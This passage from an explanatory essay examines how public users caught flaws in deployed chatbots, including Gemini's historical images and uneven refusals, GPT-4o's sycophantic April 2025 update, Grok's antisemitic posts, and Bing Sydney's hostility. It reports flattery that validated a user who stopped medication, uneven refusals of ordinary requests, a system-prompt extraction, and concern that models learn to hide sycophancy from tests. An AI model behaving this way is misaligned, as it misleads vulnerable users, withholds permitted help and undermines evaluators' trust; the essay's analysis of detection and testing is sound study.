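However, this is far from proof of a plan to falsify history, and an employee's old posts can't show how the software worked. Gemini also didn't consistently exclude white people. Robertson's request for the Founding Fathers produced almost exclusively white men, and Fleming himself noticed that the pixies he requested all seemed to be white. The historical pictures didn't serve progressive politics either, because, as Robertson observed, showing a nineteenth-century Senate full of women of colour erases the discrimination that kept them out of it.

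The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* argues instead that conservative commentators seized on technical inaccuracies as proof of a "woke" agenda. This helps to explain why the reaction was so loud, but the pictures were still wrong.

Overcorrection for bias explains the images better than a deliberate plot does. In *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, Albergotti (2024) argued that Google had tried to reduce bias and made technical errors in the guardrails around its models. As this account would predict, the errors appeared in response to requests that implied a race without naming one.

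Overcorrection doesn't explain why users found the errors before Google did. On launch day, Google claimed "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*. The harms it listed there were the ones its guardrails covered, such as violent and sexual content. A tester trying to elicit violent images has little reason to request a picture of a pope. If Google also tested the diversity tuning, it may have checked mainly whether the pictures showed a range of people, and the flawed version would have done very well on that measure.

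Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, thought Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time they had, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes" and "robust evals and red-teaming" on 27 February, and in August the company cited better evaluation sets among the improvements behind the feature's return. These remedies offer only modest support for Willner's view, because companies tend to promise more testing after any failure. Still, testing a dozen historical prompts before launch would very likely have exposed the problem.

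The charge of bias is more plausible for the refusals. If Gemini refused requests for white subjects more often than requests for Black ones, the standard for what counted as sensitive was uneven, whether or not anyone intended it. Fortune (2024) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company still did not know why its model "leans left in many cases". Brin said this was unintentional and that other companies' chatbots would give similar answers if people tested them as deeply.

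### Why Google kept the text chatbot running

After Gemini stopped producing images of people, users turned to its written answers. Some equated Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Others failed to condemn paedophilia outright, which Google told Fox News on 24 February was "appalling and inappropriate". In India, supporters of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, were angry about Gemini's answer when asked whether he is a fascist, and some people called for tough laws.

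None of this led Google to withdraw the text chatbot. Instead, it changed individual answers, and Pichai's memo, which covered both text and images, promised a broader review. *The Gemini Incident Continues* describes repeating some of the requests that had drawn complaints a few days earlier. By then, Gemini would write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, which it had reportedly refused to do before, but it still would not recommend that people in a malnourished country eat more meat.

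Google's decision to pause images of people but not text probably had more to do with the product than with how serious the text answers were. Opinions and refusals appear throughout Gemini's text, so Google had no separate feature to pause, and taking the chatbot offline would have left Google without its main competitor to ChatGPT.

The text complaints were also harder to prove. A refusal might be a fluke, and to show bias a user had to make the mirror-image request and compare the two answers, as with Zo. The essay's author noticed that Google tended to fix examples quickly once millions of people had seen them. Anyone who asked the same question afterwards could not tell whether Google had corrected the model's general behavior or only that one answer.

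## How did a flattering ChatGPT update pass its tests and get withdrawn within days?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed ChatGPT's manner in every kind of conversation, so the company had to restore an older model and could not just pause one feature, as Google had with Gemini. Before launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's formal tests, and its flattery had probably helped it in the A/B test.

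### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In that Friday's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive in conversation. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

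By Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI says its staff spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday the company considered it clear that the model was not behaving as expected. Counting from Altman's remark would cut the detection delay to two days at most and lengthen the response time to about three, but he had admitted only that the model had an annoying habit, not that the release had failed.

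Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. Free users had the older model back overnight, and paying users got it on Tuesday.

People had been posting examples all weekend. In one, an X account critical of AI posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered "good for you" and praised the user's courage (VentureBeat, 2025). Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145. A Reddit user pitched "shit on a stick" as a gag gift and reported that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised spending $30,000 on it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes part of the reply, which described the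 product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift".

People chose the most extreme screenshots, so these can't show how often ordinary users got such answers. But OpenAI did not dispute the pattern, and wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI later confirmed that the system prompt's instruction to "match the user's vibe" had not caused the flattery, although the prompt had seemed responsible for a day or two. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written on X that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.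 The new prompt included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Other observers noted that the "vibe" phrase had been in the prompt since long before the update, and the newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the update had brought new weights as well as a new prompt.

### How several improvements added up to a fault

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

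In one of the changes, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal in training. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may click it when an answer is right or when it is merely pleasant. Together with the other changes, the new signal weakened the influence of what OpenAI calls its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

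A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how reweighting can reverse a result. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful café, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The primary score is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. A second score, for how much users like the answer, is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the primary score has weight *w* and the liking score has the remaining weight, the total reward is

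*R* = *w* × (primary score) + (1 − *w*) × (liking score).

| Weight of the primary score, *w* | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose the developer starts with a weight of 0.75 on the primary score and wants to make three changes, each of which happens to lower that weight by 0.05. Any one change alone leaves the candid answer well ahead, so testing them separately reveals no problem. Together they lower the weight to 0.60, and the flattering answer gets the higher reward, even though both answers and their individual scores are the same as before. Over many training prompts, a small difference in reward can greatly change the model's manner.

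OpenAI did not publish the real weights or explain what the primary signal measured. It also did not describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have tested its explanation directly. It is unclear, too, how new the use of these clicks was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on 29 April, described thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models. Three days later, the company's post-mortem said the update had introduced the signal based on them. Willison was surprised that this was apparently the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Perhaps it had used them before in some less direct way.

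Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the teams working on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room on the Monday, reviewed the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account blamed several changes, but both accounts treat users' approval as a large part of the cause.

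### Why the formal tests raised no alarm

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good". None of the evaluations used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process.

This omission is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already identified the behaviour as a fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI could also have built on existing work. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists public datasets for the purpose. OpenAI was working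 on such tests in April, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but launched the update before finishing them.

The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were of little use against flattery, which harms sincere users who want to hear that a bad decision is a good one. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. But a model can answer a plain medical question soundly and still congratulate someone who says they have stopped taking their medication. Red teamers might have tried a message like that, though a routine update to GPT-4o may have had no red teaming.

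The A/B test favored the flawed version. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and they gave the few that scored best for intelligence and safety to a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people come back to a useful product. But people may also come back to a product that flatters them, and the return rate does not distinguish between the two reasons.

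### Would a larger A/B test have helped?

A larger test reduces errors due to chance. If, to use invented figures again, 55 percent of 1,000 test users prefer the new version, the true figure for all users is probably within about three percentage points of that. With 100,000 test users, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. With a larger test, OpenAI would have known more precisely how many people liked HH and would have launched it with more confidence. It would still not have known whether HH's praise was deserved, because the test did not measure that.

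OpenAI's A/B tests also overlapped too much with the model's training, since both relied partly on users' thumbs ratings. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will improve its results in a test that measures approval.

A longer test might have done better. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Goldman at first enjoyed it when ChatGPT called her outline "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts, but she later began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Not everyone develops such doubts, though, and nothing in the test users' daily visits to HH suggests that they were tiring of it.

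Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, thought the problem went beyond one company's mistake, calling it "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind ChatGPT). His criticism is fair when a test measures only whether people like the answers, but "inevitable" is too strong, since a developer can measure something else in the same test. OpenAI did so a few months later in early A/B tests of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, estimating from a random sample how many of the model's answers were sycophantic.

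### Did OpenAI's testers recognise the flattery?

Only the spot checks, which staff did by hand, gave any warning. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because the test users had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

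Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check on HH. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts could both be true. Staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the formal testing, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But in OpenAI's account the testers had a vague unease that the company could understandably discount, whereas in the newspaper's the responsible team had correctly identified the fault before the launch and the company went ahead anyway.

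The newspaper's version is probably more accurate, because several employees contributed to it and OpenAI's wording seems chosen to allow for some of its details rather than deny them. But the sources for the Slack channel are anonymous, and they spoke after the update had become notorious, when people who had objected had good reason to remember doing so clearly. The messages that would settle the matter are not public. Georgetown Law's brief, written four months before the newspaper's investigation, listed among its open questions what OpenAI had known about the risk and who had authorised the release.

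According to both accounts, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than the testers' judgement. Waiting would have done OpenAI very little harm, since the older model worked and no deadline is known to have forced the launch. If the company had spent a week finding out why HH felt wrong, someone might well have asked it about a terrible business idea. There was still a case for not letting testers veto whatever felt wrong, because a few specialists have their own tastes and might hold back changes that most people would welcome.

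### Why did the public reject what the test users had liked?

Most of the public may not have rejected the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but a majority could still have liked it or not noticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand had complained, there would have been half a million complaints. An A/B test counts every participant's clicks, whereas on social media a few angry people with good examples can outweigh many contented users who post nothing. VentureBeat (2025) later reported that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming. OpenAI has not published what share of users liked or disliked the update.

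People who complained online also had better evidence than the test users. Someone in an A/B test typically sees an answer about their own idea and has no particular reason to doubt a compliment. On Reddit and X, people could see ChatGPT telling many strangers that they were brilliant, which made the compliments worthless. Many of them began asking about absurd made-up plans instead of their real ones, such as the "soggy cereal cafe" that ChatGPT said had potential. They already knew the idea was bad, so a single answer was enough to expose the flattery.

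The problem was also easier to notice because the change was sudden. One Reddit user, whose friend was asking ChatGPT about relationship troubles, wrote that the chatbot had been good at this in the past but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. Test users had gone through the same change, but they were few and scattered among people who still had the old model. The full rollout changed everybody's ChatGPT within about a day, so people who compared notes could see that the cause was the update and not how they had asked.

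The flattery was also crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, said people were talking about sycophancy that week only because GPT-4o was so bad at it.

### What did OpenAI change afterwards?

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, including those of personality, could block future launches even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Georgetown Law's brief noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. Most of the later evidence also comes from the company.

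OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy evaluations within about three months, at least for one major launch. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5 in August, includes a test on a fixed set of messages that could draw out sycophantic answers. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less often for paying users.

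These improvements are large, but the results may overstate them. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, and the system card does not make clear whether the same kind of scoring produced the test results. If it did, the results share a weakness with the April A/B test, because OpenAI judged the model on a measure it had also used in training. Adler had warned in April that a developer who tries to train sycophancy away may instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The measurements on real conversations offer some protection against that, but only if the scoring detects subtle flattery.

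OpenAI included no section on sycophancy in two later system cards, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result, but outsiders can no longer follow the score from one default model to the next.

Both cards do report tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for how the model responds to users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI introduced evaluations of this kind in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and by November had made them part of its standard safety review before a launch. The 2026 versions simulate long conversations in which an artificial user keeps pressing the model, and they count an unsafe reply at any point. These tests cover some of the most dangerous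 results of sycophancy, but a model could pass them all and still overpraise every user's business plan.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise of fuller release notes. In August 2024 it had told users that it would like to explain exactly how an update changed GPT-4o's responses but did not yet know how. In the note for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode on 7 June 2025, five weeks after the post-mortem, OpenAI warned under the heading "Known Limitations" of odd variations in pitch and unintended sounds resembling advertisements. The 2026 notes on the default models describe changes of tone, and one from March lists teasing phrases that OpenAI was trying to remove, such as "You'll never believe…", but most are a few sentences long and list no limitations. OpenAI did disclose in February 2026 that it had accidentally reduced the time one model spent thinking on 10 January and had corrected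 the mistake on 4 February.

The release notes do not mention an alpha phase for any later update. This is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped the idea, because it had promised the phase only for some cases and might have recruited volunteers through other channels.

OpenAI's monitoring after release did catch at least one fault quickly. On 6 June 2025 the company announced it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. The new version was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated tools, rather than the public, detected a problem: an increase in content flags. Such tools depend on answers that set off a flag, however, and a compliment to someone hoping to open a café would not obviously do so.

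The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so they don't show how often a worry about behaviour stopped a launch. They do show that OpenAI launched one model despite a bad result. In August 2026 the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1 percent of its replies acceptable, down from 96.7 percent. OpenAI launched it after online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses on the subject, and said it would look into the discrepancy.

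This partly resembles April 2025, when good results from real users also outweighed a warning. But the online experiments of 2026 looked for bad answers, whereas those of 2025 had counted satisfied users. The simulated conversations were also deliberately harder than normal use. OpenAI had explained in an earlier system card that its offline tests are closer to a worst case, while online measurements show how common a problem is. A model can therefore get worse on the hardest cases without any visible change in the average. With self-harm, though, rare, hard conversations matter most, and an online experiment with a limited number of users may include very few of them.

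## What makes a flaw fast to catch?

Microsoft took Tay offline within hours of its first racist posts, but Google needed about twenty days to accept that Gemini's pictures were wrong, and OpenAI needed at least three days to accept that GPT-4o was flattering people. The three flaws had a lot in common, which helps explain why the public caught them, but they also differed in ways that help explain the delays.

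### Seven features that help

A flaw is easier to catch if it shows in a single answer. It also helps if a layperson can judge the answer, if anyone can reproduce the flaw, and if a screenshot is enough to prove it. People find common flaws sooner than rare ones, and they notice a sudden change in behaviour more readily than a constant fault. Complaints reach more people when someone with a large audience makes them.

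| Feature | Tay | Images of people in Gemini | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows in a single answer | Yes | Yes for historical pictures, no for uneven refusals | Yes, if the user's idea was plainly bad |
| A layperson can judge it | Yes | Yes for most historical pictures | Yes for absurd ideas |
| Anyone can reproduce it | Yes, with "repeat after me" | Usually, once people knew what to ask for | Apparently, while the update was live |
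| A screenshot proves it | Yes | Yes for historical pictures | Partly, since a compliment may be deserved |
| Common | Yes, in replies to trolls | Probably not in ordinary requests | Probably |
| Departs from a recent baseline | No, new product | No, new feature | Yes |
| Someone with an audience objects | Yes, including Zoe Quinn | Only from the eighteenth day | Yes, including Emmett Shear |

The public can catch a flaw that lacks some of these features. A flaw that has most of them can still remain in a released chatbot for weeks if it rarely comes up, as with Gemini's inaccurate pictures of popes.

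### How many reports a flaw produces

A simple model shows how some of these features combine:

reports per day = conversations per day × share affected × share recognised × share posted.

The share affected is the fraction of conversations in which the flaw occurs. The share recognised is the fraction of those conversations in which the user notices something is wrong, and the share posted is the fraction of those users who say so publicly.

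Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a flaw occurs in 1 of 10, or 10 million. If 1 in 10,000 of the people affected recognises the flaw and posts about it, there are 1,000 posts a day. Now suppose a different flaw occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 a day. If 1 in 100 of the people affected recognises it, ten people a day do, and if 1 in 100 of those posts about it, there is one post every ten days on average.

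An affected conversation is equally likely to lead to a post in both examples, so the numbers of posts differ only because one flaw is more common. But a common flaw can draw nearly as few posts as a rare one if it is hard to see. Suppose the flaw in 1 of 10 conversations is a slight bias that only 1 user in 100,000 recognises, and 1 in 100 of the users who recognise it post about it. A flaw that affects 10 million conversations a day would then lead to one post a day.

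Users are more likely to recognise a flaw if it shows in a single answer, if a layperson can judge it, or if the chatbot behaved differently the week before. They are more likely to post about it if they have a convincing screenshot, because people complain more readily when they can prove their point.

These shares can rise once a story spreads. After Debarghya Das's post about Gemini, people began asking for popes and Vikings, so the flaw occurred in more conversations. They also knew what to look for and had a reason to post what they found. If each of the three shares doubles, the number of reports rises eightfold. This may be why complaints about Gemini stayed mostly on Reddit for ten days and then forced an admission within two days.

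There is some evidence that people can learn to recognise flaws. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a tool that helps ordinary users look for bias in image generators. Four months later, 15 of the 17 participants who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of such harms, and about half said they had since looked for biases in AI systems in their daily lives. The sample is tiny, though, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

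### Telling a new fault from the usual complaints

A company also has to distinguish reports of a new flaw from its usual complaints. Suppose it normally gets 10,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 100. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. If complaints arrive independently, it is about the square root of the average, and the square root of 10,000 is 100.) If a new flaw adds 100 complaints a day, the first day's total will be around 10,100, one standard deviation above normal. Chance alone produces a total at least that high on about one day in six.

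Over *n* days, the extra complaints total 100*n* and the standard deviation of the total is 100√*n*, so the excess is √*n* standard deviations. If the company wants three standard deviations before it rules out chance, it has to wait nine days.

More generally, if the flaw adds *x* complaints a day and the daily standard deviation is *σ*, the wait is

*n* = (3*σ*/*x*)² days.

A flaw that adds 1,000 complaints a day is obvious on the first day. One that adds 50 a day takes 36 days to stand out, and one that adds a single complaint every ten days would take millions of days.

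Real complaints probably vary more than this, because outages and news stories bring them in bursts. With a standard deviation of 300, the flaw that adds 100 complaints a day would take 81 days to stand out. Sorting complaints by subject can make the wait much shorter, provided someone has already created a category that fits the flaw. If only 100 of the 10,000 daily complaints normally concern flattery, their standard deviation is about 10, and another 100 are unmistakable on the first day.

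A flaw that others can reproduce is faster to catch, mainly because a single report can be enough to convince the company. An engineer who can repeat a user's request and get the same bad answer doesn't need to wait for hundreds of complaints.

### How ordinary users confirm a fault

Researchers had studied this kind of detection before ChatGPT existed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as people detecting, understanding or investigating a system's harmful behaviour through their daily use of it. The paper describes four phases: someone notices a problem by chance, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. In practice the phases overlap, and many audits never reach the last one.

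Their main example is the tool Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users then put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the result, so a user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.

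Few of the users had relevant expertise, but they ran a controlled experiment by changing one thing at a time. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it, but its testers had not anticipated what users would do with it.

In January 2019, a researcher complained that the same tool's preview of a picture of two women and two men cut off both women's heads and neither of the men's. Few people joined in, and hardly anyone ran further tests. Shen and colleagues note that the people who started the two audits had Twitter followings of similar size. They suggest that the race test was easier to copy and vary, or that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open. Because the tool and the platform were the same, the comparison suggests that timing and luck matter as well as the features of the flaw.

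Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets from four of these audits, including the racial cropping one. In each, 86 to 94 percent of participants posted only once. In the cropping case, 69 percent of the tweets were mainly emotional reactions, and fewer than 6 percent proposed an explanation. The people whose tweets spread furthest were mostly not the most frequent tweeters, and more of them had large followings. Li and colleagues conclude that outrage and repetition seem especially important in getting companies to respond. This is plausible, though they can't separate the effect of the outrage from that of the evidence that prompted it.

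One of their cases shows how little attention a flaw can get without a large audience. Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs in the style of old paintings, turned people of colour into white Europeans. Users began to complain in about May 2020. The fault was visible in a single picture, and the Android app had over a million installations, but the researchers found only 1,440 relevant tweets in twenty months, just over two a day. No celebrities and very few newspapers took up the matter.

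Public attention is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later it found no illegal discrimination, though critics doubted its methods. By contrast, users of Booking.com got little publicity when they showed that a guest who chose the lowest mark for everything still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. A company that waits for evidence beyond a public outcry before it accepts a flaw is therefore not always stalling.

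### Galactica and its expert users

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, about two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The demo lasted two days according to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, and three according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), which dates the withdrawal to 17 November 2022. Both figures fit a release on 15 November if the three-day count includes the first and last days.

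A flaw that only experts can judge may still be caught quickly if experts use the product. Most people can't tell whether a summary of a research paper is accurate, but many of those who tried Galactica's demo were academics, and they found errors almost at once. According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, the model attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers wrong or biased every time, yet authoritative in tone. Another researcher noticed that searches for "queer theory" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of a filter.

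The public was less likely to catch subtler faults, such as biases that a screenshot of a single answer would not prove. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* warned that the model could reinforce existing inequalities in whose work gets cited. It also noted that Galactica had learned from published science, which already leans towards positive and certain results.

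Meta's reason for withdrawing the demo is not entirely clear. The company said it appreciated the feedback and had paused the demo. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Ross Taylor, who led the research, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the criticism had been overblown but had reached a critical point. He added that the true reasons for taking the demo down would astonish people, and that he wasn't sure he could discuss them. The outcry is the best available explanation, but Taylor's remark suggests there may have been other reasons.

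### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X, so its mistakes are as visible as Tay's were. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. xAI later said the cause was an update that had gone live at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before and had run for sixteen hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That puts the shutdown at about 3 pm on the 8th. The flaw had almost every feature that helps, including a sharp break from the previous day's behaviour.

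xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate immediately. If so, the detection delay was at most thirteen hours, and Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew of the problem. The company did not say whether its staff or X's users noticed first.

xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions for Grok to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct. Other restored instructions were to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the conversation engaging. xAI said it identified these lines through experiments and that they had made Grok echo extremist posts. Musk similarly attributed the behavior to Grok being too compliant with users.

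There are two good reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which an instruction to mirror users doesn't easily explain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also reports that xAI had changed Grok's current, published instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, thought that a single sentence of this kind could produce a large number of such posts.

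The timing gives xAI's account some support. If the published instructions had been enough by themselves, the worst posts would probably have begun during the weekend, but they came on the Tuesday. However, the old and new instructions, for which xAI was responsible, both encouraged Grok to cause offence, so they could easily have reinforced each other.

Two earlier faults in Grok were less offensive, but users exposed them too. In May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball or taxes, and anybody could see that the answers were irrelevant. In February 2025, xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users would have had trouble proving this from the answers alone, because leaving out a name is not obviously an error. But they found the instruction when they asked Grok to share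 its reasoning. An xAI engineer confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. Letting users see a system's reasoning can therefore help them find flaws that are hard to detect in its answers.

### Sydney and the complaint that went nowhere

On 23 November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. The user had threatened to report its rudeness, and Sydney had replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The representative who answered asked whether this was "regarding a Bing issue" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

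Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020. The feature was a forerunner of the new Bing, which Microsoft opened to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. About a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot could adopt an unintended tone in sessions of fifteen or more questions, but said most people would not run into this.

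That was probably true, but journalists were holding long conversations on purpose. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page. On 17 February, in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns each and users to fifty turns a day. The limits prevented the long sessions in which the hostility tended to appear, but they did not correct the model.

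Two days later Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, then pointed to the forum thread, and Parakhin conceded that his team had missed some cases.

The November complaint was public, specific and correct, yet Microsoft had not detected the flaw. A report is useful only when somebody at the company understands it and passes it to a person who can act. Microsoft introduced the limits 86 days after the forum post, but only ten days after the February launch. The 86-day figure overstates the delay for the new Bing, since the model in India was an earlier one and Microsoft could have supposed that the newer model behaved better.

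Some of Microsoft's staff may have known more than Parakhin did. Bloomberg reported that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix disturbing responses that went back to November. But the spokesperson it quoted said only that Microsoft had learned from the earlier tests and was still tuning its techniques, which doesn't establish that anyone had read the thread. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the thread.

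Sydney's hostility was easy to recognise and easy to capture in a screenshot. The November complaint described much the same behaviour that Roose's conversation later showed to millions of readers, but the complaint had no audience and was posted where nobody was looking for that kind of problem.

### What speeds up the response

Central hosting, a working earlier version and embarrassment all shorten the time a company takes to respond to a flaw, but they don't necessarily affect how soon people notice it. Embarrassment gives the company a reason to hurry once it has accepted that the flaw is real.

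A company can acknowledge a flaw quickly and still take months to remove it. Twitter apologised for its cropping tool within days of Madland's post but did not remove the tool until May 2021, nearly eight months later. Twitter was certainly embarrassed, and it controlled the service, but it probably had no replacement ready, because removing automatic cropping meant changing how pictures appeared throughout the site.

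Portrait AI's developer had less reason to hurry because the flaw received little press coverage. In the app's description, the developer later apologised to people of colour, explained that the AI had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans, and promised a fix "soon". The fix had not arrived when Li and colleagues published their paper in 2023. Rolling back to an earlier version would not have helped if that version had learned from the same portraits.

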